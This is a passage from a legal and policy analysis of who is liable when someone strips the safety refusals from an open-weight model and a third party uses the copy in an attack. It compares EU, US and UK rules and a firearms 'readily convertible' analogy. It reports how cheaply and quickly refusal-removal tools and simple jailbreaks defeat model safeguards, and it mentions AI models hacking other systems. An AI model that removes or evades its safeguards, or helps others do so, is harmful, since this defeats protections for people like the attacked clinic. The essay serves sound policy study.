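A host like H would probably be the hardest party for V to sue successfully. It could also have the most money, since Nvidia has bought Hugging Face. Under Britain's rule for abuse-image generators, a host loses its protection if it learns what a file is and leaves it up. That rule would be easy to copy for files that are clearly illegal. It would work less well for stripped models in general, because a host that received a complaint would have to guess whether the file was meant for crime, and it might remove everything to be safe.

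### Research, speech and other websites

Restrictions on stripped models would hinder some research. NCITE needed such models to show Congress what they do, and its scientist Samuel Hunter told Michigan Public that police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Britain's testing defence is one way to protect this work, but researchers must get approval first, which favours established institutions over independent researchers. Restricting supply while leaving possession legal would do less damage, since researchers who already had a copy would not become criminals.

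A ban on removal tools in the United States would also face a free-speech challenge. American appeals courts have accepted that computer code can be protected speech, but the law can sometimes still restrict what the code does. A 1998 federal statute already prohibits supplying tools designed primarily to get around digital locks on copyrighted works. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine publisher from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech, but held that Congress could regulate its function.

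That precedent would help a legislature that banned a narrow class of removal tools, though the legislature would have to explain what harm the ban prevented and why the ban did not cover far more speech than necessary. A research paper about how refusals work would have a much stronger claim to protection than a program. Model weights are harder to classify, because nobody writes them line by line and people cannot read them.

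Finally, a stripped model removed from one site can reappear on another. Weidmann says he is already working to keep his tool available if platforms start removing stripped models, and the DVD program stayed easy to find after the court's order. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can strip a model themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that this is different from offering one on a mass scale. He is probably right that removal from a major site would put off some casual users. In V's case, whether H's decision to keep the file made a difference would depend on what U would have done without it. It did if U took the first stripped model listed on H's site and would otherwise have given up. If U would have found the same file elsewhere within the hour, V would have trouble proving that H caused the injury, even without Section 230.

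## The view that the law should divide duties between developer and modifier

A legislature can impose duties on both the developer and the modifier, just as an injured person can sue both. The developer would have duties about what it releases, and the modifier about what it changes. This seems fairer than making either of them answer for everything, because the developer released a model whose refusals were easy to remove and the modifier chose to remove them. It is hard to decide which changes are big enough to give the modifier duties, and who is responsible for the smaller ones.

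Lawmakers can divide regulatory duties and liability. Regulation requires people to act in advance, such as by testing a model, and lets an authority fine those who don't. Liability rules determine who compensates V after harm occurs. The European Union has a separate law for each, and the two laws treat M quite differently.

### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took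 more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines sets the threshold for the modification at one third of the computation used to train the original model. A modifier who crosses it has to document only the changes and the new training data. The Commission wanted businesses to customise models freely, and it expects very few of them to reach the threshold. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

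To see how far M is from the line, suppose that D's model has 70 billion weights and that D trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. If M fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, the figures are:

- M's fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion × 10 million, or about 4 × 10^18 operations.
- D's original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10^24 operations.
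- One third of D's training: about 2 × 10^24 operations.

The number of weights is the same in each calculation and cancels out, so the rule in effect compares amounts of text. To become a provider, M would have to fine-tune on five trillion tokens, about 500,000 times more than M used, which would take the resources of a large company.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also lists fixed thresholds, which are useful when a modifier cannot find out how much computation the original took. The lower one, for ordinary general-purpose models, is a third of 10^23 operations. M's fine-tuning is still about 8,000 times too small.

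So M has no duties as a provider. D has few, because its training run also falls short of 10^25 operations. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from most of the documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. If D's licence qualifies as free and open-source, which its ban on criminal use might put in doubt, D needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. Neither party has a duty under these rules to make the model refuse anything.

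That would change if the Commission decided that the model posed systemic risk, or if D had used about 60% more computation. D would then have to assess and reduce those risks even though it had published the weights, and M would still have no duties.

Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot", since the modifications that matter most for safety need almost no computation. A quick and cheap conversion is a reason to regulate under the American factors for convertible guns, but a reason to leave the modifier alone under the one-third rule.

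The criticism of the measure is right, but a lower threshold may achieve less than critics expect. The Commission was deciding who should keep records about a model, and better records of M's work would not have protected the clinic. A threshold low enough to cover M would also cover every business that fine-tunes a model for its help desk. Those businesses would probably comply, but someone who anonymously removes models' safeguards would not.

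### California's vetoed alternative

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that kept the original developer responsible for cheap modifications of its model. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned one of these models took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Copies with less fine-tuning counted as derivatives of the original, and the original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent both its own model and these derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm".

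California's threshold was close to the one the Commission later chose, because 3 × 10^25 is just under a third of 10^26. But the rules differ in an important way below the threshold. In Europe, a modifier below it has no provider's duties, and the developer's duties depend on the original model. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to consider modifiers like M before publishing a model.

No developer can control what strangers do with released weights, as opponents of the bill objected, but the bill required reasonable care rather than control. A developer can take care before release by testing how easily the model's refusals can be removed. The objection is stronger when they can be removed easily, because a developer that cannot make them sturdier may have no way to comply except to keep the weights private. A duty about derivatives could then become a limit on open release.

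Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, a year before he signed the convertible-pistol law. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, even though a smaller model could be just as dangerous in some uses. His objection could also apply to the European thresholds.

The bill would not have helped V. D's model is about sixteen times too small to be covered, and the bill defined a critical harm as something like mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general would have enforced the duty of care, and the bill gave victims no new right to sue.

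### The new Product Liability Directive

Compensation in Europe will soon depend partly on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software is a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

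V would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused V damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it as long as V shows that it is likely.

Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market legally becomes its manufacturer. If product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. The directive does not use the amount of computation to decide whether a modification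 is substantial.

Removing a model's refusals clearly increases the risk, so M's twenty-cent change could count as a substantial modification even though it is far below the one-third threshold. The Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a court has no obvious reason to use that threshold here. But the first condition could help M. A careful developer will have considered copies with the safeguards removed in its risk assessment, as OpenAI did, and M could then argue that the change was foreseen. It would be odd if D's diligence relieved M of liability. V could reply that the recitals of the European Union's directive, the explanatory passages at its front, describe a substantial modification without this condition.

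M has a simpler defence, because a product is on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and M is a private individual who uploaded a file for free. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. M would probably not be a manufacturer at all, although V could still sue M for negligence under national law.

The same exclusion could protect D if D were a university or a charity. But a free product can still be supplied as part of a business, and one example in the recitals is a product supplied in a sponsoring campaign. The directive might therefore cover a company that publishes models to promote its other sales. Ramakrishnan thinks American product law might also cover such a company.

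The directive works better for commercial modifiers. A company that removes a model's safeguards and sells access to it would be a manufacturer if a court found the modification substantial. So would a firm that customised D's model, accidentally removed its refusals and supplied the result to customers. The firm could be liable even if it was not careless, though it has a defence if it proves that the damage relates to a part of the product it did not change. If D gave its model away non-commercially and a business built it into a product, the injured person can claim from the business but not from D.

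### Did D consent to the modification?

If D is commercial, it would argue that its model was safe when released and that M created the defect later, which is normally a defence. V would answer, as the plaintiff did in *Hoover*, that the safeguard was inadequate from the start.

V's second answer comes from the directive's definition of control. A manufacturer cannot use the later-defect defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, and control includes modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Open-weight licences generally permit people to modify the model, so on a literal reading, D might have consented to what M did.

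D would reply that its licence forbade criminal use and that nobody asked permission to remove the refusals. The recitals also say that a manufacturer does not consent to someone adding a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But an open licence gives permission to modify the model. Developers may respond by writing licences that allow fine-tuning but expressly forbid removing safeguards. Such a clause would not stop anyone like M, but it might determine who has to pay for the harm.

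Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. This won't help D much, because researchers found long ago that fine-tuning easily removes refusals. The defence doesn't cover a known defect that nobody could fix. D would do better to argue that people are not entitled to expect refusals that withstand fine-tuning when nobody knows how to build them.

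If V does prove a defect, U's crime does not reduce D's liability. The directive applies this rule whenever a third party's act also caused the damage, and its recitals give the example of someone exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. The American law that shields gun makers does the opposite, treating the crime as the sole cause in a design claim. D's licence cannot limit V's claim either, because the directive overrides contract terms that would do so.

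The directive formally divides responsibility between the two parties, since each can be a manufacturer and the injured person can claim from both. In V's case, though, D is probably the only party who could be liable under the directive, and D may not be liable either.

### Hacker and Holweg's two-part test

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg try to align the EU's AI Act and Product Liability Directive. They propose a test that combines a computation threshold with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification creates new risks or increases existing ones. A modifier who made a substantial change under this test would become both a provider under the Act and a manufacturer under the Directive. Small firms would have simpler compliance rules but the same liability.

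If a modification has to meet both parts, the law still doesn't cover M's cheap fine-tuning. To cover models stripped of their safeguards, it must treat a modification's consequences as enough on their own.

A consequence test would also cover more modifiers who weaken safeguards by accident. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals, so many firms could become manufacturers without knowing it. They would have a reason to test their models, which they do not have under a computation threshold, but they could no longer be certain of their status by checking a number in advance.

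Hacker and Holweg would also have the original developer test the base model with standard benchmarks and the modifier test the modified version in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can run the same request through both versions. When only the modified version produces the harmful answer, Hacker and Holweg think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification. The original developer would generally not be responsible for risks that arise only from the way others apply its model, unless, for example, it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.

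This comparison works well for the failures it was meant to catch, such as a maintenance assistant that relies on outdated manuals, but badly for models stripped of their safeguards. D's model would refuse U's request and M's copy would comply, so the comparison would always lead to blaming M. It cannot show whether the refusals were easy to remove, because that only becomes apparent when someone tries to remove them. A fair version would require D to fine-tune its own model before release and publish the results.

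### Williams, Schuett and Anderljung on where to regulate

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford describe three options for governments. A government can regulate modifiers directly, require original developers to reduce the risks from modification, or do neither and clarify how existing law applies. The researchers expect the second option to be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

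They are reluctant to regulate all modifiers, partly because there are so many. Microsoft's service for using and customising OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Modifiers include individuals, academics and multinationals, and many know little about how the underlying model was made. The original developer is usually better funded and easier to find.

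They also give a reason unrelated to refusals for distrusting computation as a measure. They cite work by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a finished model. Most of the techniques in that work raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training. A modifier could therefore make a model much more capable while staying far below the one-third threshold.

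For direct regulation of modifiers, they suggest combining specific criteria with a general one, such as whether the modifier had reason to believe that the change would make the risk unacceptable. That general criterion would suit V's case, because M removed the refusals on purpose and knew at least roughly what the model would then do. A firm that fine-tuned a model on harmless customer questions might have had no reason to expect an unacceptable risk, unless D had warned it.

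Their preference for acting upstream is weaker for open weights. The developer cannot restrict changes once it has published the weights, so its duty to deal with modification is largely a duty about what to publish and when. They also acknowledge that verifiable examples of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a given harm. A legislature might reasonably want more evidence before imposing duties on thousands of businesses.

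### Zhang on fine-tuning as reconfiguration

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use. Zhang holds that fine-tuners should be liable because they reconfigure a model's capabilities, changing its behavioural limits and its risks. Each party's responsibility would depend on its actual ability to control the model. Fine-tuners would owe a duty of care throughout the process, with separate rules for the training data. They would also be responsible for new capabilities that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and would have to disclose risks and keep records.

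This describes M better than calling M a user does, because M changed what the model would do for everyone who downloaded the copy. But Zhang contrasts reconfiguring a model with merely using capabilities it already has, and removing a model's safeguards falls somewhere between the two. M changed the model's limits, but its ability to help with an attack came from D's training, and concentrating on M's changes risks overlooking that contribution.

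The record-keeping duty would be useful against businesses. If V sued a firm whose help-desk model had lost its refusals, the records would show what data the firm used and whether it tested the result. But M would be unlikely to keep records, and even less likely to hand them over.

### The Senate proposals of autumn 2026

American senators also considered dividing duties, though mostly between developers and users. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a draft that included a duty of care for the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks", according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Stan adds that the government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court.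 Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes another idea, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps.

An advantage of these powers is that they would apply while D still controlled the weights. None of the reported terms covers modifiers, and the negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. Cruz said he was concerned about biological and nuclear threats, so the senators probably did not have an attack on one clinic in mind.

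Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed an explicit division of liability, with AI companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The senators reasoned that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

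The senators were reacting to incidents in which AI companies' own models had broken into other people's systems, where there may be nobody between the company and the operator. M doesn't fit either of Hawley's categories well, because M neither designed D's model nor deployed it against the clinic. A court might treat M as the designer of the stripped copy, but a legislature that wants this result should put it in the statute.

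Recklessness is also harder to prove than negligence, because it usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. V could try to show that D knew how easily the model's refusals could be removed and published it anyway. D would answer that many respectable organisations publish models on the same terms. At the hearing on Hawley's plan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm went further and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also thought existing state tort law could adapt to AI, and V is relying on that.

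The House draft on suing AI developers is the CLAIM Act, proposed by Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It would directly help people in V's position because it covers suits by third parties. Law360 reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic risks the same day as Trahan's proposal. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

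### Who pays when M has no money

Suppose that V wins an American negligence case with damages of $10 million, and the jury attributes 30% of the fault to D, 60% to M and 10% to U. These shares are invented, and a real jury might well blame U much more. Suppose also that M is insolvent. Apportionment, the division of damages among the parties at fault, then depends on which rule the state uses.

Under joint liability, often called joint and several liability, each defendant owes V the whole sum. V can collect all $10 million from D. D can then recover $1 million from U, if U can pay, but nothing from M, which is insolvent. Some states instead divide an insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault. D's share of the fault is three times U's, so D takes on $4.5 million of M's $6 million and U takes on $1.5 million.

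Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so V collects $3 million from D and $1 million from U but does not recover the other $6 million.

| Rule | D pays in the end | U pays | V receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, D absorbs M's share | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Joint, D and U split M's share | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Several | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |

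If U is also penniless or impossible to find, D pays the full $10 million under either version of joint liability. Under several liability, V receives only $3 million.

When the modifier cannot pay for the loss it caused, several liability leaves the unpaid part with the victim, who did nothing wrong, while joint liability makes the developer pay it, even though the developer was less at fault than the modifier. The developer can object that dividing blame carefully means little if it ends up paying almost everything. The victim can reply that the developer released the model to people it knew nothing about, and so took the risk that one of them would be unable to pay.

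Many states mix the two rules. In New Jersey, a defendant generally owes the whole sum only if it bears at least 60% of the fault, and in Minnesota only if it bears more than half. D would therefore owe $3 million in either state, although courts there might be among the more willing to let V's claim against D go ahead. In New York, a defendant with half the fault or less generally owes all of the economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. If V's $10 million consisted of $6 million for economic losses and $4 million for pain and suffering, D would owe $7.2 million.

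Some courts make an exception when a party negligently failed to protect the victim from someone else's deliberate wrong. That party must then cover the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. In a state with several liability, this could add U's $1 million to D's bill, but probably not M's $6 million, because M did not set out to injure anyone.

The European directive would help D less. If D supplied a defective model commercially, it would owe V the whole $10 million, whatever M and U had done. The directive lets a company that has paid seek reimbursement from other businesses liable under it, but U would not be one of those businesses, and M probably would not be either. D would have to pursue them under national law and would again need to find someone who can pay.

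## Whether a released model is "readily convertible"

V's claim against D depends heavily on how easy M's work was. If removing the refusals took rare skill and a lot of money, D could argue that hardly anyone would do it. ATF wrote the eight factors in its rule for guns and gun parts, so a court could apply them to a model only by analogy, but each has a fairly clear counterpart for a model with published weights. D's model has 70 billion weights, far more than the models people run on cheap laptops and far fewer than the biggest open-weight models of 2026.

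### Time, ease and expertise

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, Noam Schwartz's AI security company, tested models whose refusals had been removed with free software. The Irish Times published the Financial Times' report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room and wrote code for stealing credit-card details and stories describing child sexual abuse.

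Ten minutes is about half the time ATF's tester needed to build a gun from the Polymer80 kit. The report gives no time for Gemma. It describes which questions the models would answer but not how accurate the answers were.

The largest models take longer. Anthropic removed the safeguards from a copy of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Z.ai launched in August 2026. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the job used about 2,200 processor-hours, which would be eleven or twelve days on eight processors. The courts in the rifle cases counted a gunsmith's hours, but here a computer does most of the work. M's own labour seems the better measure, because that is what would deter M. Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks after the launch to finish its safety work, but altered copies were online within days of the weights' release.

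The ease of removing safeguards and the expertise it requires have changed the most. Schwartz told NPR that the work once required a senior data scientist at a leading AI company, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. The software automates nearly all of the process. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing safeguards used to take someone more informed and persistent.

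Some evidence supports D's position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) adds that removing them gets harder as models get bigger. Anthropic estimated that a team with previous experience could have removed GLM-5.3's safeguards in about 600 processor-hours instead of 2,200, so experience still matters at that scale. It probably matters much less for a model of D's size, which existing software can handle.

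### Equipment and expense

Schwartz's $400 laptop would not be enough for D's model. OpenAI's model with 116.8 billion weights takes up about 65 gigabytes. At the same level of compression, D's would take up about 39 gigabytes, far more than a cheap laptop can hold in memory. M would need a powerful workstation or a rented server.

Removing safeguards from larger models takes more computing hardware. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes software for testing models before and after their safeguards are removed. Running on eight data-centre processors, the software could remove safeguards from models with up to about 300 billion weights. For a Llama model with 405 billion weights, the researchers had to work separately on a compressed version. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is too large for anyone's home equipment, but Hadley calls this "a logistics barrier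 rather than a safety property".

Courts have disagreed about how much the equipment needed for a conversion matters, as with the machine shop in *Smith* and the $65,000 of tools in *Seven Miscellaneous Firearms*. Someone removing a model's safeguards can rent processors by the hour, so their purchase price is a poor measure of how hard the work is.

If Britain's household-tools test for imitation firearms were applied to AI models, a small model on a laptop would probably count as readily convertible and GLM-5.3 would not, even though GLM-5.3 is far more dangerous.

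The rental bill for GLM-5.3 was about $4,400, or roughly $1,200 for the experienced team. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 to remove the safeguards from a Llama 2 model the same size as D's, which cut its refusal rate to about 1%. Training a capable model from scratch costs far more. At the $2 per processor-hour implied by Anthropic's figures, the 2.1 million hours OpenAI used to train its open-weight model would cost $4.2 million.

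M might also have avoided the expense by downloading a copy whose safeguards someone else had removed. The cost of conversion therefore matters less for U, who paid nothing.

### Parts, scope and feasibility

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms that the underlying capabilities stay in the weights, so M did not need to find any missing parts. D's model therefore resembles the M14-type rifle that already had every component it needed. A model that never learned a dangerous subject is more like a kit with a part missing.

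The change is also small in scope. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama models on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Removing the refusals did not significantly change the models' accuracy, but it made them more willing to help. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the modified models complied with up to 95%.

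D has the most to say about feasibility, meaning whether the process damages the object. One of the two removal methods that Dombrowski and colleagues tried made answers to harmless trivia questions worse, usually by 10 to 30 percentage points. But the loss was smaller in larger models, and the other method caused almost none. Hadley also warns that stripping can degrade a model and that the outcome is uncertain for the largest ones.

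The GLM-5.3 result is more recent and less helpful to D. The model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards, and it did no worse on science questions. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, as Vonk points out, so its choice of what to publish deserves some suspicion. But a science test would miss some kinds of damage, whoever ran it. V's lawyer would want a measurement of how well D's stripped model performs the task U gave it.

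Together, the factors make D's model look readily convertible. It is closer to the Polymer80 kit than to the guns that needed a master gunsmith, even allowing for the rented server. GLM-5.3 is harder to classify, but needing a few thousand dollars and some technical experience would not have kept the weapon in *Smith* from counting as readily convertible.

### Larger models and the safety gap

The eight factors measure how easily someone can convert an object, not how dangerous the result is. That danger is fairly obvious for a gun but not for a model.

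Dombrowski and colleagues estimate this by multiplying the share of dangerous requests a model complies with by its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They call the difference in this score between the original and stripped versions the safety gap. In the Llama family, accuracy rose from about 55% for a model with one billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. If both complied with 95% of requests after stripping, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. If both complied with 5% with their refusals intact, they would score about 0.03 and 0.04.

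So the original models look almost equally safe at every size, but once their safeguards are removed, the larger models are more dangerous than the smaller ones. A developer that tests only the version with refusals will miss most of this increase in danger. The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen models.

A model that picked answers at random would get about a quarter right, so it would score about 0.24 if it complied with 95% of requests. The questions are harmless, so a model might do worse on a real weapons problem than its score implies. The researchers also studied only two model families, both now old and neither designed to resist tampering.

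Some models do not refuse dangerous requests reliably to begin with. Llama 3.3 complied with them much more often than the other Llama models did, even before anyone altered it. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from this same model, so it may have chosen an easier model to strip than it realised.

Hadley describes a broader test by Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation he directs, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. But across the whole sample, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and 15% began with a warning and then gave the harmful content.

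Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's refusals without changing the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. According to Vonk, the 64% was for the unaltered model and the 100% was for the copy with its safeguards removed.

Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had even fewer safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology. In weapons terms, such a model needs no conversion. In V's case, if U could easily have obtained the same help from D's original model, M could argue that removing the refusals made no difference, and D would lose its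 main defence.

### A function the model already had

A Glock switch gives a pistol a new function, and Glock can say that someone else made the part. D's own training, however, produced the model's ability to help with the attack on the clinic, and M removed only the behaviour that kept people from using that ability.

This makes the case against D stronger than the comparison with Glock suggests. A disabled machine gun or a starter gun with a blocked barrel is a closer match, since in both a barrier prevents something the object could otherwise do. D's model could even meet the stricter wording of the National Firearms Act, which covers weapons that someone can readily "restore", because M brought back something like the model as it was before refusal training.

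The comparison fails in one respect that helps D. A starter gun can start a race without being able to fire bullets, so its maker could leave that ability out, but D's model needs to understand software flaws to program well.

Some modifiers do add capability, which goes well beyond removing refusals. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how the company trained its own open-weight model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. If M had put a similar effort into teaching D's model to attack computers, M would have created much more of the danger and D much less, and the comparison with a conversion part would fit.

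### A crime in one case and usually lawful in the other

Converting a pistol to automatic fire is generally a crime in the United States, but fine-tuning a model usually is not. Open-weight developers invite people to fine-tune their models. Removing refusals may breach a licence, but no general law forbids it.

The difference helps D in one way. In gun law, "readily convertible" means convertible into something the law already restricts. A legislature has barred private citizens from having new machine guns, and the test extends that ban to things that can easily be made into machine guns. Nobody has made an equivalent decision about stripped models. Before treating D's model as dangerous because people could strip it, a court would have to explain what is wrong with having a stripped model.

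The same difference hurts D on causation, however. Glock can point to an illegal conversion, but M's alteration was probably lawful and certainly common. A court is less likely to treat an ordinary, expected act as a superseding cause. D would have to rely on U's crime instead, but that was also foreseeable.

The lack of a criminal law also means that D has to rely more on its safeguards. The risk of prison must deter some people from converting a pistol, even when the part costs less than $20. M faced no comparable risk. If D knew that only the model's refusals kept people like U from misusing it, D had more reason to find out how long those refusals would last.

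### One conversion and any number of copies

Each additional converted pistol requires buying another pistol and another switch and repeating the work. M converted the model once, and everyone who visited H's site could get the result.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that the Financial Times used, told the newspaper that it had produced more than 3,500 models stripped of their safeguards, which had been downloaded 13 million times, or about 3,700 times each on average. The figures are his own, and one person can download many times, but even a small fraction of 13 million would be far more than any gunsmith could supply.

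A court should apply the factors differently to a model because a converted model can be copied. Gun cases consider what an ordinary person could do, because each owner has to convert their own weapon. With a model, it hardly matters that most users lack the skill, as long as one person has it and shares the result. Sharing also lowers the cost per person, so if removing the safeguards cost $4,400 and 1,000 people download the model, the cost is $4.40 each.

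No one can undo the conversion, either. A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also points out, whereas police can seize a machine gun. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that people can modify altered copies and upload them again, and that each step makes it harder to say who is accountable. D could not even be sure that a stripped model came from its own weights.

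This makes a careless release more serious, since the effects of a mistake that one person exploits can reach thousands of people. It also makes M more blameworthy, because most of the harm from copying comes from M's decision to upload the stripped model. D's best reply to V is that D supplied one file and M chose to supply the dangerous one to the public.

The largest models are a partial exception. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but few people own the hardware to run it. Hadley points out that this obstacle would disappear if someone hosted a stripped model of this size in a country with permissive laws, because anyone with an account could then use it.

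### Is a general-purpose model a weapon?

*VanDerStok* creates another obstacle for V, because an object must be a "weapon" before it matters how easily anyone can convert it. D's model writes emails and fixes software. Like the industrial tools that the Supreme Court left outside the Gun Control Act, it would fail this requirement even if someone with no training could remove its safeguards in a minute.

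OpenAI's experiment supports D, at least for the models of 2025. The company trained its model to be as dangerous as it could, and the result still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its own "High" level of biological risk. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published a worst case instead of testing only the safe version.

That evidence has quickly become dated on hacking. In one test of building complete attacks on a browser component with known flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, according to Vonk. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users because of its hacking abilities, succeeded in 56. CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models, used different scoring and put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. It still called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber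 operations so far.

Even GLM-5.3 is arguably not a weapon, because its abilities can also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues accept. They report that defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The Court inferred the Polymer80 kit's purpose partly from its name. D's model has no single purpose that a court could infer, though M's copy might if M had advertised it for attacks.

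A legislature could avoid this difficulty by setting a level of dangerous capability and applying the convertibility test only to models above it. Congress did something similar when it named starter guns in the Gun Control Act. An American executive order of June 2026 is a step in this direction. According to Hadley, it directs agencies to decide how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", although the pre-release review it sets up for these models is voluntary.

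V does not have to prove that D's model is a weapon to win a negligence claim, just as someone injured by a meat grinder would not have to prove that the grinder is a weapon. The model's ordinary uses still count in D's favour when a court weighs the burden of a precaution.

### What a finding of convertibility would prove

If a jury found D's model readily convertible, V would have strong evidence that D should have expected someone like M. D could hardly call the removal extraordinary when free software did most of it. In New York, the same finding would support the argument that won in *Hoover*, that the safeguard was inadequate from the start.

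Whether a model counts as readily convertible would depend on when that is measured. A pistol's mechanism and a model's weights both stay the same after release. Conversion parts for the pistol may get cheaper, but the tools for altering models improve quickly, and work that needed a specialist a few years ago may now need only a laptop. D's care should be judged by what people could do when it published the model. That standard might protect a developer whose model came out in 2023, but it would not protect D if working tools already existed. Weidmann says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

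The finding would be much weaker evidence that D was careless. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are. If that is true of every open-weight model, the test treats a developer that worked hard on its safeguards the same as one that barely tried. A legislature that used the test alone would in effect ban open release, even of small models that could do little harm.

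Ready convertibility also would not show that D's model caused V's injury. U might have found an equally capable stripped model elsewhere, or found prompts that got around the original model's refusals. And if D could have made the refusals only slightly harder to remove, so that M needed an hour instead of ten minutes, the attack on the clinic would probably still have happened. V would need evidence that a sturdier safeguard existed and would have prevented M from removing it or made removal difficult enough that M gave up.

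## Whether models can be built to resist removal

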